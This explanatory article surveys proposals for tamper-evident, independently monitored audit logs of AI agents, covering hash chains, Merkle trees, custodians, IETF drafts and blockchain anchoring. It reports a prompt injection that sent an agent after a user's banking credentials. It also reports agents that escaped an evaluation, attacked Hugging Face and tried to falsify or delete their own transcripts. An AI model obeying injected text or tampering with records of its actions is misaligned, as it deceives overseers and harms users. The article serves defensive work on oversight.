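# Independent monitoring of AI agents across organisations, with cryptographic audit trails

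## What an AI agent records, and who can change it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Most agents leave a log, a file that lists what the agent did and in what order. When something goes wrong, an engineer might use the log to find the fault, or an auditor might use it to check whether anyone approved a payment. The software that runs the agent usually writes the log, and the operator, the organisation that deploys and directs the agent, usually keeps it on its own machines. A supplier, customer or regulator who doubts the log often has nothing to compare it with.

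Independent monitoring refers to several proposals to change this. Some would have a party outside the operator's control write its own record of the agent's actions. Others would let the operator write the record but make later changes detectable, using cryptography and an outside party to hold the proof. Both approaches aim to produce an audit trail, an ordered record of an agent's actions and authorisations that someone else can check later.

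*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents should in principle be easier to check than people, because designers can build an agent to record its own activity automatically and in detail, which no human employee does. In practice, it finds, visibility remains limited. Meanwhile, agents have taken on more consequential work. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

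### How an agent run works

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the harness turns this text into action by passing messages between the model and its tools. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model is hosted on a provider's server in a data centre and answers queries over the internet, while the harness runs elsewhere. A run is one pass from the first instruction to the agent's final answer.

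*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions and working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run on the computer. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives the user a final answer and the turn ends.

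In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model's first reply contains a summary of its reasoning and a request, labelled with an ID, to display the file. The harness runs the command and adds an entry with the same ID and the file's text. The model never accesses the file directly, and the harness records both the request and the result. A log of the run is a long list of entries like these.

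The prompt can't serve as a log because the harness shortens it. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed list of items. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, describes similar summaries. It also explains that when Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, the main conversation gets back only a summary of what the subagent did. To keep a full history, a harness therefore has to save each entry as it happens. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine.

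The model provider may also hold a copy of its side of the exchange, but nobody can count on that. Bolin notes that under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, the company keeps a customer's decryption key but none of the customer's data.

### A purchase that two firms dispute

Suppose a manager at firm A tells the firm's AI purchasing agent to buy laptops. The agent exchanges messages with a sales agent that firm B runs. A confirmation box appears in the manager's chat window. The manager clicks it, and the purchasing agent instructs a bank to pay firm B $50,000.

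Firm A receives forty laptops from Firm B and complains that it ordered fifty, at $1,000 each. Firm B answers that the order was for forty, at $1,250 each. Both orders come to $50,000, so the bank's record of the payment is consistent with either claim.

The firms also disagree about who approved what. Firm A's log records the manager's click but not the quantity or price on the screen at the time. The manager remembers seeing fifty. Firm B says that its terms were plain and that whatever the manager saw is firm A's responsibility. Each firm's log was written by its own harness and supports its own side.

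### Who can alter the log

Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code can run any command its user could type, and the log is an ordinary file in that user's home directory. If firm A's agent is set up this way, it can change the record of its own behaviour unless the operator restricts it. Operators can also make the agent ask before it edits a file or runs a command. This access is not evidence that agents tamper with their logs, but an agent could damage its log unintentionally, for example when asked to free up disk space. An outsider could also supply the instruction. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a case in which hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract the user's credentials. Similar text in a supplier's message could, at least in principle, direct a purchasing agent to delete a line from its log.

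The harness determines what goes into the log, so it can produce a misleading record without altering anything afterwards. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a real example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three together, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nothing in those records was false, and they appeared complete. The researchers noticed the missing calls only because their test setup separately recorded the traffic between harness and model. Of 365 unaltered records from the harnesses they tested, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A harness that omits rejected replies in the same way could have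 left part of firm A's negotiation out of the log without anyone at firm A knowing.

Firm A's staff have the most obvious reasons to change the log. The manager may have approved a bad price without checking it, or an engineer may have set the agent's spending limit too high. The firm as a whole has ten laptops, or $10,000 at its own price, at stake in what the log contains. Companies have long had several people handle the same record so that if one employee tampers with it, another notices. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) mentions this practice. It helps firm B much less, because firm B worries that everyone who handles the record works for firm A.

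The remaining party is whoever stores the log, perhaps a cloud company or an archive. Haber and Stornetta considered a service that keeps a copy of each client's document. The service could read, corrupt or lose the document, or collude with the client to vouch for a false date. Accidental loss deserves as much attention as fraud. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) presents a teaching case about a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. One hour of the firm's authorisation records is lost in a storage migration, and an auditor can no longer tell whether one of the emails was approved. The auditor has to report the question as undecidable, because the missing record doesn't show that approval was never given.

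### Edited, missing or untrue

"Can we trust the log?" runs together three questions, and a log can pass on one while it fails on another.

A log has integrity if no one has edited it since the harness wrote it. Firm A's log would lack integrity if the original entry had read "40 at $1,250" and an employee changed it to "50 at $1,000" a week after the laptops came.

A log can be incomplete even if nobody has edited it. If firm B's agent sent a final message with revised terms and firm A's harness never saved it, every line in the log could be exactly as the harness wrote it and the log would still mislead. Zhao borrows a distinction from ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditing, which separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). In Zhao's email case, the agent's log passes its cryptographic checks and lists three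 emails, but the mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The gateway's record does not show who sent the fourth, since a person could have used the same account.

A complete, unaltered log can still contain falsehoods. Part of the difficulty in judging whether an entry is true is that a single log mixes text from different sources. Dai and colleagues separate the agent's own words, which they call narration, from the tool output that the harness records. If the model wrote "I have ordered fifty laptops" in firm A's log, the entry is good evidence that the model produced the sentence but rather poor evidence of an order.

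The entry for the manager's click is similarly weak, because it shows only that someone using the manager's account pressed a button in the agent's chat window. Zhao cites a draft internet standard on agent identity under which such confirmations do not amount to authorisation unless they are tied to a grant, which is a permission from a separate authorisation server stating what the agent may do and for whom. A grant that named fifty laptops at $1,000 would largely settle what firm A authorised, but it would not show what the manager had understood or what firm B's agent agreed to.

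Dai and colleagues sort the faults in a record into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. Whether a false entry damages the log's integrity depends on when the falsehood was introduced. An employee who later rewrites an entry damages the log's integrity, but a harness that records the wrong number when an order is placed does not, because the log never held a different number. A check for edits will therefore detect the employee's change but miss the harness's error.

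### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Methods for detecting edits predate AI agents by decades. Haber and Stornetta, then at the telephone-research company Bellcore, started from the example of the laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, the scientist leaves none blank, and a notary may stamp it at intervals. People trust the notebook because tampering leaves marks on the paper and an outsider has looked at it. A digital file offers neither safeguard, since anyone can change it without leaving a trace on the disk. Haber and Stornetta therefore aimed to certify the data itself, whatever it was stored on.

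A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a string of fixed length. It is easy to compute, but finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible. If someone changes "40" to "50" anywhere in firm A's log, the log no longer matches its original hash. The firm can give the hash to an outsider without handing over the log.

A digital signature is a tag on a message that identifies the signer. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. The signature ties the message's content to the signer's key, which is useful if firm A later denies having supplied the log. However, firm A can still edit the log before signing it.

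A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. The client sends the service a fingerprint of a document, and the service adds the date and time, signs the combination and sends it back. The service never sees the document and need not store anything. If firm A had stamped its log on the afternoon of the purchase, a log edited the following week would no longer match the stamp. But Haber and Stornetta note that time can pass between a document's creation and its stamping, so in general a timestamp is evidence only against back-dating. Firm A could still write a false log and have it stamped a minute later.

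The service might also lie about the time, and most of the 1991 paper is about preventing that. In one scheme, each certificate includes data from the one before it, so the service cannot backdate a new certificate without contradicting those that other clients already hold. (A hash chain applies the same idea to the entries of a single log.) Another scheme has no central service. The document's fingerprint is fed into a random-number generator to select *k* other users, who must each sign the date. A forger therefore needs a document whose fingerprint selects only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of users are dishonest, the forger should expect to try about *ε*<sup>−*k*</sup> fingerprints. With half the users dishonest and fifty signatures required, that is 2<sup>50</sup>, or roughly a thousand trillion attempts.

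Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state the principle more generally. To show that a document existed before some moment, its owner has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. The owner can show that it was created after some moment only if it contains something nobody could have predicted before then. A log that stays inside firm A until the dispute begins does not meet the first condition.

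Dai and colleagues place Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) in a line of research on tamper-evident logging. They write that these methods can reveal whether a logger has changed what it stored, but not whether the stored account matches what happened. Checking for events that were never logged, or were logged falsely, requires another source of information about the run.

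### Other parties' records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for collecting information about AI agents from more than one place. Chan and colleagues were concerned that governments and the public lacked basic knowledge of where, why, how and by whom agents were being used. They assessed three measures: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

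An agent identifier is a label on what an agent sends out, such as a header on its requests to another company's service. It might show only that some agent was involved, or it might identify a particular one. In a payment, the bank, the other party or both could see it. Chan and colleagues propose letting an identifier carry an "agent card" with details including the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. A regulator who received complaints about an agent carrying out financial scams could then match the identifier in the transactions to a card, and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. If firm A's agent had carried an identifier, firm B and the bank could at least have linked the order and the payment to the same agent.

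Real-time monitoring flags problems as they occur and does not require anyone to keep a log. Activity logs are used to review what happened afterwards. Chan and colleagues observe that both the company running an agent and the provider of each tool or service it uses can keep a log, a point that much later work builds on. The company can see all the agent's inputs and outputs, while a service provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. In the laptop case, the bank knows about the $50,000 but not the negotiation.

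Chan and colleagues offer these measures as options to study and don't recommend adopting them immediately. Their main worry is privacy. If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, records about agents are close to being records about their users, and a government or company could use them for surveillance. They suggest collecting less where the risk is lower, and giving each reader only as many records, and as much detail, as the reader's purpose requires. They also point out that when a user runs a downloadable agent on private hardware, there may be no company involved that could keep a log.

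Two years later, Srikumar and Nguyen found that the practical obstacles remained. They give the example of a bank that uses agents to handle new clients. A full log would record every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with another agent, which would become too expensive to store and process. Even if the bank were willing to pay, the data would be scattered among parties that do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format for what an agent's trace should contain, with privacy protections included from the start.

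### Five positions

Proposals for improving this situation differ on who should write the record, who should hold it and who should be able to read it.

- The operator writes and signs its own log, and deposits the log or its fingerprints with a custodian, an outside party that the operator cannot make change them.
- An outside observer sees the agent's actions directly and writes a record of its own.
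- The organisations that deal with one another through agents, such as firm A, firm B and the bank, each keep a record and compare them.
- Outside investigators work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff as well as its logs.
- The operator goes on monitoring its own agents, because outside monitoring brings costs and risks that may outweigh what it adds.

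## Signed logs written by the operator and held by a custodian

The case for letting the operator write the log rests largely on the time between writing an entry and having a motive to change it. On the afternoon of the laptop purchase, nobody at firm A had much reason to falsify the log. A motive to change "40 at $1,250" appeared only when the delivery arrived and the argument over forty or fifty laptops began. The operator keeps its log as before, but a custodian holds a cryptographic proof of the text, created before anyone stood to gain by editing it, so later changes can be detected.

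The operator also sees more of what the agent does than the bank or firm B can. If it already keeps a log, it only has to add software that computes fingerprints and a way to send them out. The custodian needs only a count and a single fingerprint, with no access to firm A's systems, so firm A's prices and suppliers stay private. An honest operator also benefits, because it couldn't show that its log was unaltered if it kept the log entirely to itself.

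There is also a commercial argument for these logs. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source recorder for agents by Brian Kuan, who says vendors adopt such logs voluntarily because they help close deals. When a customer's security team asks what an agent did with the customer's data, it usually gets a paragraph the vendor wrote about itself. A log the customer can test is a better answer. Kuan hopes to sell a hosted service that stores the proofs, so he is not a neutral judge of the demand.

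### A chain of three entries

Suppose firm A's log of the purchase has three entries. Next to each entry's text, the harness stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and then computes a new fingerprint over the two together. If *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end", the fingerprint of entry *i* is

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(text<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

with a row of zeros in place of a predecessor for entry 1. Real fingerprints from SHA-256, the usual hash function, run to 64 characters. The table uses invented ones of four.

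| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager asks for laptops, budget $50,000 | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Order to firm B: 40 laptops at $1,250 | 3fa9 | b71c |
| 3 | Instruction to bank: pay firm B $50,000 | b71c | 08de |

A week later, an employee changes entry 2 to "50 laptops at $1,000". The entry's fingerprint is now, say, 5e42, which doesn't match the recorded b71c. The employee can overwrite b71c with 5e42, but entry 3 still lists b71c as the fingerprint of entry 2. Correcting this changes entry 3's own fingerprint from 08de to, say, c960, so the employee replaces that too. Entry 3 is the last entry, so every fingerprint now matches, and the log looks as if firm A had ordered fifty laptops from the start.

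Rebuilding a longer log this way takes little time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, timed a hash-chaining recorder written in Python at about 48 microseconds an entry. At that speed, an operator could rebuild a million entries in under a minute. Signatures stop an employee who lacks the signing key from doing this, but firm A itself has the key and can sign the new version.

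A checkpoint lets a custodian detect the rebuilt log. Suppose firm A sent the custodian the line "3 entries, latest fingerprint 08de" on the afternoon of the purchase. The rebuilt log ends in c960, which doesn't match, and finding a false history that ends in 08de would require breaking the hash function. If someone instead deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, but the custodian knows from the count that there were three.

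A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what. If firm A had also deposited a checkpoint after entry 1, that checkpoint would still match, and a reader would know that the change was in a later entry. Frequent checkpoints therefore help locate an edit. They also leave fewer recent entries that the operator can still rewrite freely because no outsider has a fingerprint of them yet.

Without an outside checkpoint, a chain catches careless edits, and edits by people who can reach one line but not the rest of the file. It doesn't catch an operator who edits an entry and re-seals the chain. The documentation for Kuan's recorder, PyPI's *halo-record*, nevertheless states that a chain the operator holds alone proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, and fails only to prove that none are missing. Kuan repeated the claim on Hacker News in July 2026, posting as brian_kuan, in *Show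 HN*. A reader correctly objected that a holder who can delete a bad day's entries and re-seal the chain can also edit them and re-seal it. Kuan replied that a schedule of checkpoints supplies what is missing, and that a vendor who skips one leaves a visible gap.

### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the same history as a checkpoint taken at entry 1,000,000, firm A has to supply the links for the nearly one million entries in between. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter.

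In a tree, each entry's hash covers only that entry. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>, the harness hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together to get *h*<sub>12</sub>, and *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> together to get *h*<sub>34</sub>. It then hashes *h*<sub>12</sub> and *h*<sub>34</sub> together to get a single value, the root, which goes into the checkpoint in place of a chain's latest fingerprint.

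An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry lies under a root. To prove entry 2 to firm B, firm A sends the entry along with *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>34</sub>. Firm B hashes the entry to get *h*<sub>2</sub>, combines that with *h*<sub>1</sub> to get *h*<sub>12</sub>, combines *h*<sub>12</sub> with *h*<sub>34</sub>, and compares the result with the custodian's root. The proof for a log of four entries contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries (roughly 2<sup>20</sup>) therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Firm B doesn't have to read any other entry, so firm A can prove what it ordered without showing what rival suppliers quoted.

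A consistency proof shows that a newer log is the old one with entries added at the end. Suppose the custodian received the four-entry root, *R*<sub>4</sub>, on Monday, and the log has six entries by Tuesday. The two new entries hash together to *h*<sub>56</sub>, and the new root is *R*<sub>6</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>4</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>56</sub>). Firm A sends *R*<sub>6</sub> and *h*<sub>56</sub>. The custodian repeats the calculation, and if the result matches *R*<sub>6</sub>, it knows that Monday's four entries are still there, unaltered and in order, without having seen any of them. Most log sizes need a few more hashes than this, but the proof stays short for the same reason that an inclusion proof does.

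### Showing two readers different logs

Neither kind of proof prevents firm A from keeping two logs, such as one for firm B that records an order for forty laptops and one for its insurer that records fifty. If firm A signs both logs, deposits checkpoints for both and extends both properly, each reader's checks succeed. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork. Detecting it requires comparing the two sets of checkpoints, because neither log contains any sign of it. If firm A signed two checkpoints for the same log with the same count and different roots, that pair is itself evidence of cheating.

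Sending every reader to one custodian solves the problem as long as the custodian is honest. A dishonest custodian could still show different readers different versions of the log. One remedy is to add another party, often called a witness. A draft on agent records posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a witness as independent of whoever keeps the log. The witness checks that each checkpoint properly continues the last one, countersigns it, and publishes the countersignature where the log's keeper can't suppress it. Public logs of website certificates rely on similar comparisons.

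Some of the Hacker News commenters wanted to do without a custodian. If the vendor commits to its records in front of the customer straight away, the customer can hold the proof. This works quite well between two firms. Firm B can't forge firm A's signature on a checkpoint, so an arbitrator could accept a signed checkpoint from firm B's files. brian_kuan replied to one such suggestion that it spreads the witness's job among the customers instead of removing it. The customers would still have to compare checkpoints, because otherwise each could be holding a genuine checkpoint of a different log.

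### A SCITT profile for agents

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) sets out a full design for this division of labour. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF architecture in which one party signs statements, a second registers them in an append-only log, and others check them later. Emirdag, of the company VERIDIC, adapts it to the actions of AI agents. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper without the IETF's endorsement, dated 13 April 2026 and due to expire on 15 October 2026. In late July the IETF's tracker listed only the original version, 00, and no later one appears to have followed.

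The operator captures the agent's actions, writes the records and signs them with a key it registered in advance. The custodian runs the log, admits or rejects each record, and may never delete, change or reorder what it has admitted. Emirdag requires the custodian to be independent of the operator and to have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. A relying party is anyone who later has a question, such as an auditor, a regulator, an insurer or a counterparty like firm B. Relying parties must be able to check the records without the operator's help.

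Most of what an agent does never gets a record of its own. Emirdag asks for exactly one record for each "material action", meaning an action that does at least one of the following:

- starts, authorises or confirms a transfer of money or financial instruments
- creates, amends or ends a legal obligation
- reads, changes or sends data that regulation protects
- produces a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests
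- commits something to an outside system that nobody can easily undo

Firm A's order creates a legal obligation and its payment transfers money, so each needs a record. It is less clear whether the negotiations beforehand need one. Emirdag advises treating any action with externally observable consequences as material, which would probably include a counter-offer, but firm A's own software determines whether an action counts as material.

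The main fields of the record, applied to the laptop order, look like this.

| Field | Content for firm A's order |
|---|---|
| Action type | `contract_execution` |
| Agent and operator IDs | Stable names for the purchasing agent and for firm A |
| Times | When the action finished, and when firm A's software captured it |
| Input and outcome hashes | Fingerprints of the raw text the agent received and produced |
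| Outcome state | Completed, failed, partially completed, reversed or pending confirmation |
| Tool calls | Each tool used, with hashes of its input and output and whether it changed anything |
| Authorisation context (optional) | The permissions that the agent's access token carried at that moment |
| Principal's instructions (optional) | Limits such as a maximum price or a list of approved merchants |
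| Reasoning hash (optional) | A fingerprint of the model's reasoning |

The record shows the number of laptops in readable form only if firm A fills in an optional summary. Otherwise it holds only a fingerprint of the text, and someone has to produce the text to settle whether it said forty. If firm A has lost it or won't hand it over, the custodian can show that the agent placed an order at a certain time, but not how many laptops it ordered. Firm B could check its own copy of the order message against the fingerprint, but the copy would match only if it were identical to firm A's text to the last byte.

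The fields that help show who approved the purchase are also optional. At the lowest of Emirdag's three identity levels, the record is only required to have the agent's ID, the operator's ID and a valid signature. The next level adds the agent's permissions, and the highest adds a credential that traces the agent's authority back to the person or firm it acts for. A custodian may require a higher level for certain kinds of action. If it doesn't, the dispute over the manager's click remains unresolved.

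### The chain hash and the receipt

Each record travels with a signed header that contains its place in the chain. Emirdag computes two hashes for it:

```
content_hash = SHA-256(payload)
chain_hash   = SHA-256(content_hash ‖ prev_chain_hash ‖
                       action_timestamp_ms ‖ agent_id)
```

The payload is the record itself. The chain hash then combines the record's fingerprint, the previous record's chain hash, the time of the action in milliseconds and the agent's ID. This is the chain from the laptop example with the time and the agent's ID added, so changing either one later also breaks the links. Emirdag fixes the length and byte order of every input, because two programs that encoded the same time differently would get different hashes. The input is 76 bytes plus the length of the agent's ID, or 88 bytes for the ID "firm-a-buyer".

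The custodian can check the links without reading the payload, because the chain hash uses the payload's fingerprint. Emirdag points out that the headers still show how often an agent acts and when, and recommends guarding the headers as carefully as the records.

The header also contains a sequence number that starts at zero and rises by one with each record. The operator's signature and the custodian protect this number, which isn't an input to the chain hash. The custodian must reject any record that doesn't follow on from the last. A gap in the numbers shows that a record went missing after it was numbered, but there is no gap if the harness never recorded the action.

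Anyone checking a record later recomputes the content hash and the chain hash, verifies the signature, and confirms that the sequence number is one more than the previous record's. The record fails if any of these checks fails.

Before admitting a record, the custodian checks its format, signature, links and number, and then checks the times. The action can't be later than its capture, and the capture must fall within 300 seconds of submission. The operator supplies both the action and capture times, and the listed rules set no limit on the gap between them. Firm A could submit a record today for an action it dates to last week, and the custodian would admit it, though its late place in the sequence would look odd. The operator chooses every time in the system except the time of admission, which the custodian writes on the receipt.

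The receipt contains the record's ID, chain hash, sequence number and admission time, along with the custodian's identity, and the custodian signs it with its own key. Emirdag expects this to be the main document in an audit or a court case. If firm A attached a receipt to its order, firm B would have the custodian's signed statement that the record existed that afternoon. The receipt corresponds to one record at one position, and Emirdag argues that it gives the same assurance as a Merkle inclusion proof. This is true if the reader trusts the custodian's signature. Without a Merkle tree, a reader who wants to confirm that the record shares a history with today's checkpoint has to follow every link between them.

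Emirdag acknowledges that the main weakness is collusion. An operator and a custodian working together can fabricate, suppress or alter records, and relying parties who have only that custodian's receipts won't be able to tell. Early receipts help because once firm B holds one, the colluding pair can no longer change the corresponding record, or anything before it in the chain, without contradicting a receipt they don't control.

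### One record at a time

Chained records have to be produced one at a time. Each record's hash depends on the record before it, so the recorder can't produce record 101 until it has finished and signed record 100. If firm A's agent accepts offers from six suppliers at almost the same moment, the recorder chains the six records in the order they arrive, which may differ from the order in which the agent acted.

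Emirdag allows two ways of running the queue. The operator can number and sign the records itself before submitting them, but it must then keep track of the latest hash. Alternatively, the custodian can assign each number and return the chain hash, but each record must then wait for a reply over the network. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, an agent could register at most 20 records a second. That limit would not affect a purchasing agent but might slow one that trades shares.

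Each agent has its own chain, so one agent's logging doesn't delay another's. However, the chains don't establish the sequence of events across agents. If firm A used one agent to place the order and another to pay for it, a reader would have to rely on timestamps to tell which came first, unless the payment record listed the order record as its parent, which the format allows.

In August 2026, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, listed seven other drafts for recording what agents do, including Emirdag's. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes signed and chained records that a reader can check offline and an operator can register with any SCITT service. A further proposal on the IETF's site also covers actions that a control stopped. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026) covers permissions recorded before an agent acts, and is meant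 to be combined with Emirdag's records. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026) is for embedded hardware that can't spare the processing power to sign every record or has no way to reach a witness. A custodian whose client firms used different formats would have to support each one.

### Lighter designs

Kuan's halo-record, the package behind the Hacker News argument, requires much less work from the operator. Help Net Security puts it at about 5,300 lines of Python, and a developer can attach it to an agent with one line of code. It records each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line in a file. When a forum reader asked why he hadn't built a proxy, a relay between the agent and the model, Kuan answered that a proxy misses the database reads and file writes that happen inside the agent's own code. The recorder hashes each action's inputs, keeps only a redacted summary of them,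 and tags each record with how the evidence was collected.

According to PyPI, each halo-record checkpoint sends the witness a record count and the latest hash, and nothing else leaves the operator's systems. Anyone can run a witness, including the operator, who can keep the checkpoints in a local file, though this would not convince anyone outside the firm. Halo-record has no custodian that strangers would already trust. One forum commenter thought this was the main difficulty, since no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan acknowledged the gap and asked whether an audit firm or a standards body should fill it. He told Help Net Security that adopters were mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

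*AIVS* (Agentic Integrity Verification Standard) does not use a custodian (Stone, 2026). The latest version found is dated 4 September 2026. After a session, the operator packs the log, a summary file, a signature, the public key and a short checking program into one compressed archive. The recipient can run the check offline with only Python installed, which is convenient for a one-off exchange between firms that share no custodian.

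However, the format has a serious gap, because the hash of each line covers only seven fields: the line number, session ID, type of action, tool name, cost, timestamp and previous hash. Stone deliberately leaves out the inputs, outputs and error messages so that software can shorten long outputs or redact inputs without breaking the chain. A typical log would record the order quantity among the inputs, so Firm A could change "40 at $1,250" to "50 at $1,000" and the bundle would still pass its own check. The cost field wouldn't reveal the change even if it held the order's total price, because both versions come to $50,000.

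Stone also says the format proves exactly which JavaScript an agent ran. But the code and its hash are both stored in the inputs, outside the chain, so someone could replace them together. Emirdag's records and halo-record prevent this by putting a hash of the input in the part of the record that the chain protects. The software can then drop or shorten the original text, but nobody can substitute a different text unnoticed.

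Stone acknowledges that whoever controls the logging software can invent a consistent session from the start. The operator also supplies the timestamps and the claim that the public key belongs to a particular firm. For higher-stakes uses, Stone recommends running the logger as a separate trusted process or having a third party run it. Stone offers a separate copy of the checking program for companies that forbid running bundled scripts, but every recipient should get the program from outside the bundle, since a forger could include one that approves everything.

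### Anchoring on a blockchain

All the designs that use a custodian assume that the parties can agree on one, but firm A and firm B may not have done so before their dispute. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can rewrite it, can hold a checkpoint without the parties having to choose a custodian first.

Bindschaedler and his co-authors built their Agent Flight Recorder around this idea. The recorder chains its entries and gathers them into batches, typically of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch *t*, with root *M*<sub>*t*</sub>, and links the batches:

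*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*(*M*<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Only the 32-byte value *R*<sub>*t*</sub> and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain. A missing batch breaks the link between the batches on either side of it. Each entry's fields include the action that the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. The approval field includes the prompt that the approver saw. If firm A had used this field, its log would have contained the quantity and price on the manager's screen, at least as firm A's software reported them.

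The recorder's overhead would not be noticeable next to a tool call over a network. On synthetic workloads of 10,000 events, the full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder must build the tree and sign a blockchain transaction, though a production system could submit the transaction in the background. On 38 events from five real runs of the coding harness SWE-agent, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds.

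The cost of anchoring depends mainly on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network, then projected the price of anchoring 100,000 entries, assuming an agent produces one entry a second. They compared Ethereum's main network with a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk.

| Entries per batch | Time covered by a batch | Ethereum main network | Layer 2 |
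|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees vary widely, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The time matters because entries can be rewritten until the recorder anchors them.

The same team tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry held a fingerprint to compare. Adding Merkle trees caught those as well. Neither method caught any of the ten forks, but a comparison with the anchored roots caught all ten. These figures apply to a forger who changes an entry and leaves the rest of the log alone. An operator who rebuilt everything afterwards would escape detection by both the chain and the tree if no copy of a fingerprint existed elsewhere.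 The tests confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but they don't measure how well it would withstand a determined insider.

Even with a blockchain, the parties still need to agree on some things. Readers have to know which blockchain account belongs to firm A's recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave firm A to publish that separately, for instance in a signed statement. If firm A hadn't done so before the dispute, it could have anchored different logs from two accounts and later pointed to whichever suited it. The parties also need access to the log entries, since an anchor without the matching entry proves only that some log existed.

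Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend blockchains only in fairly narrow circumstances. They think a hash chain is sufficient for a firm's internal audits if it is kept on storage that can't be overwritten. If two firms have agreed on an auditor, a shared log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain, though the researchers didn't test their system against either. Their system isn't meant to guarantee a complete record, because the log can't reveal actions that bypass the recorder or entries omitted from a batch. Entries written after an attacker takes over the machine can't be trusted, and an operator might deliberately delay anchoring unless someone is watching the schedule.

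Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a similar architecture without building or testing it. The motivation is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators documented the agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents shouldn't depend solely on records inside an environment the agents can influence. Anchoring wouldn't have stopped the attack, but it would have made messages harder to rewrite once the system had captured and anchored them.

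Brömme notes that an anchor, like a trusted timestamp, shows only that a record existed by a certain date. When several agents submit anchors at once, their order on the blockchain can reflect fees, batching and network delays instead of the order of the work. Brömme therefore recommends a separate controller that numbers the events and links them before anchoring. This puts the events in a single queue, as in Emirdag's design. Payments, approvals and permission changes might each be anchored immediately, while routine messages wait for the next batch.

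The proposal does not protect the capture of events. Brömme warns that someone who takes over the logging software could suppress the agents' real messages to each other and anchor a harmless substitute, which would pass every later check.

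## Outside observers that write their own record

A log's custodian can preserve only what it receives, so a false entry stays false. People who favour outside observers argue that moving the log somewhere safer doesn't solve the main problem, because the party under examination still writes it. They want someone else to observe the agent's actions and record them separately.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) compares an outside observer that writes its own record to a notary. About 5,000 years ago, Mesopotamian merchants had named witnesses press their own seals into clay contracts, and court reporters and customs officers do a similar job today. Agents lack such a witness. If a bug or a hidden instruction makes an agent misbehave, the code that misbehaves also writes the log. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues write in *HANSARD* (2026) that "the record is produced by the suspects." They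 also worry about agents that expect an investigation and act with the later reader in mind.

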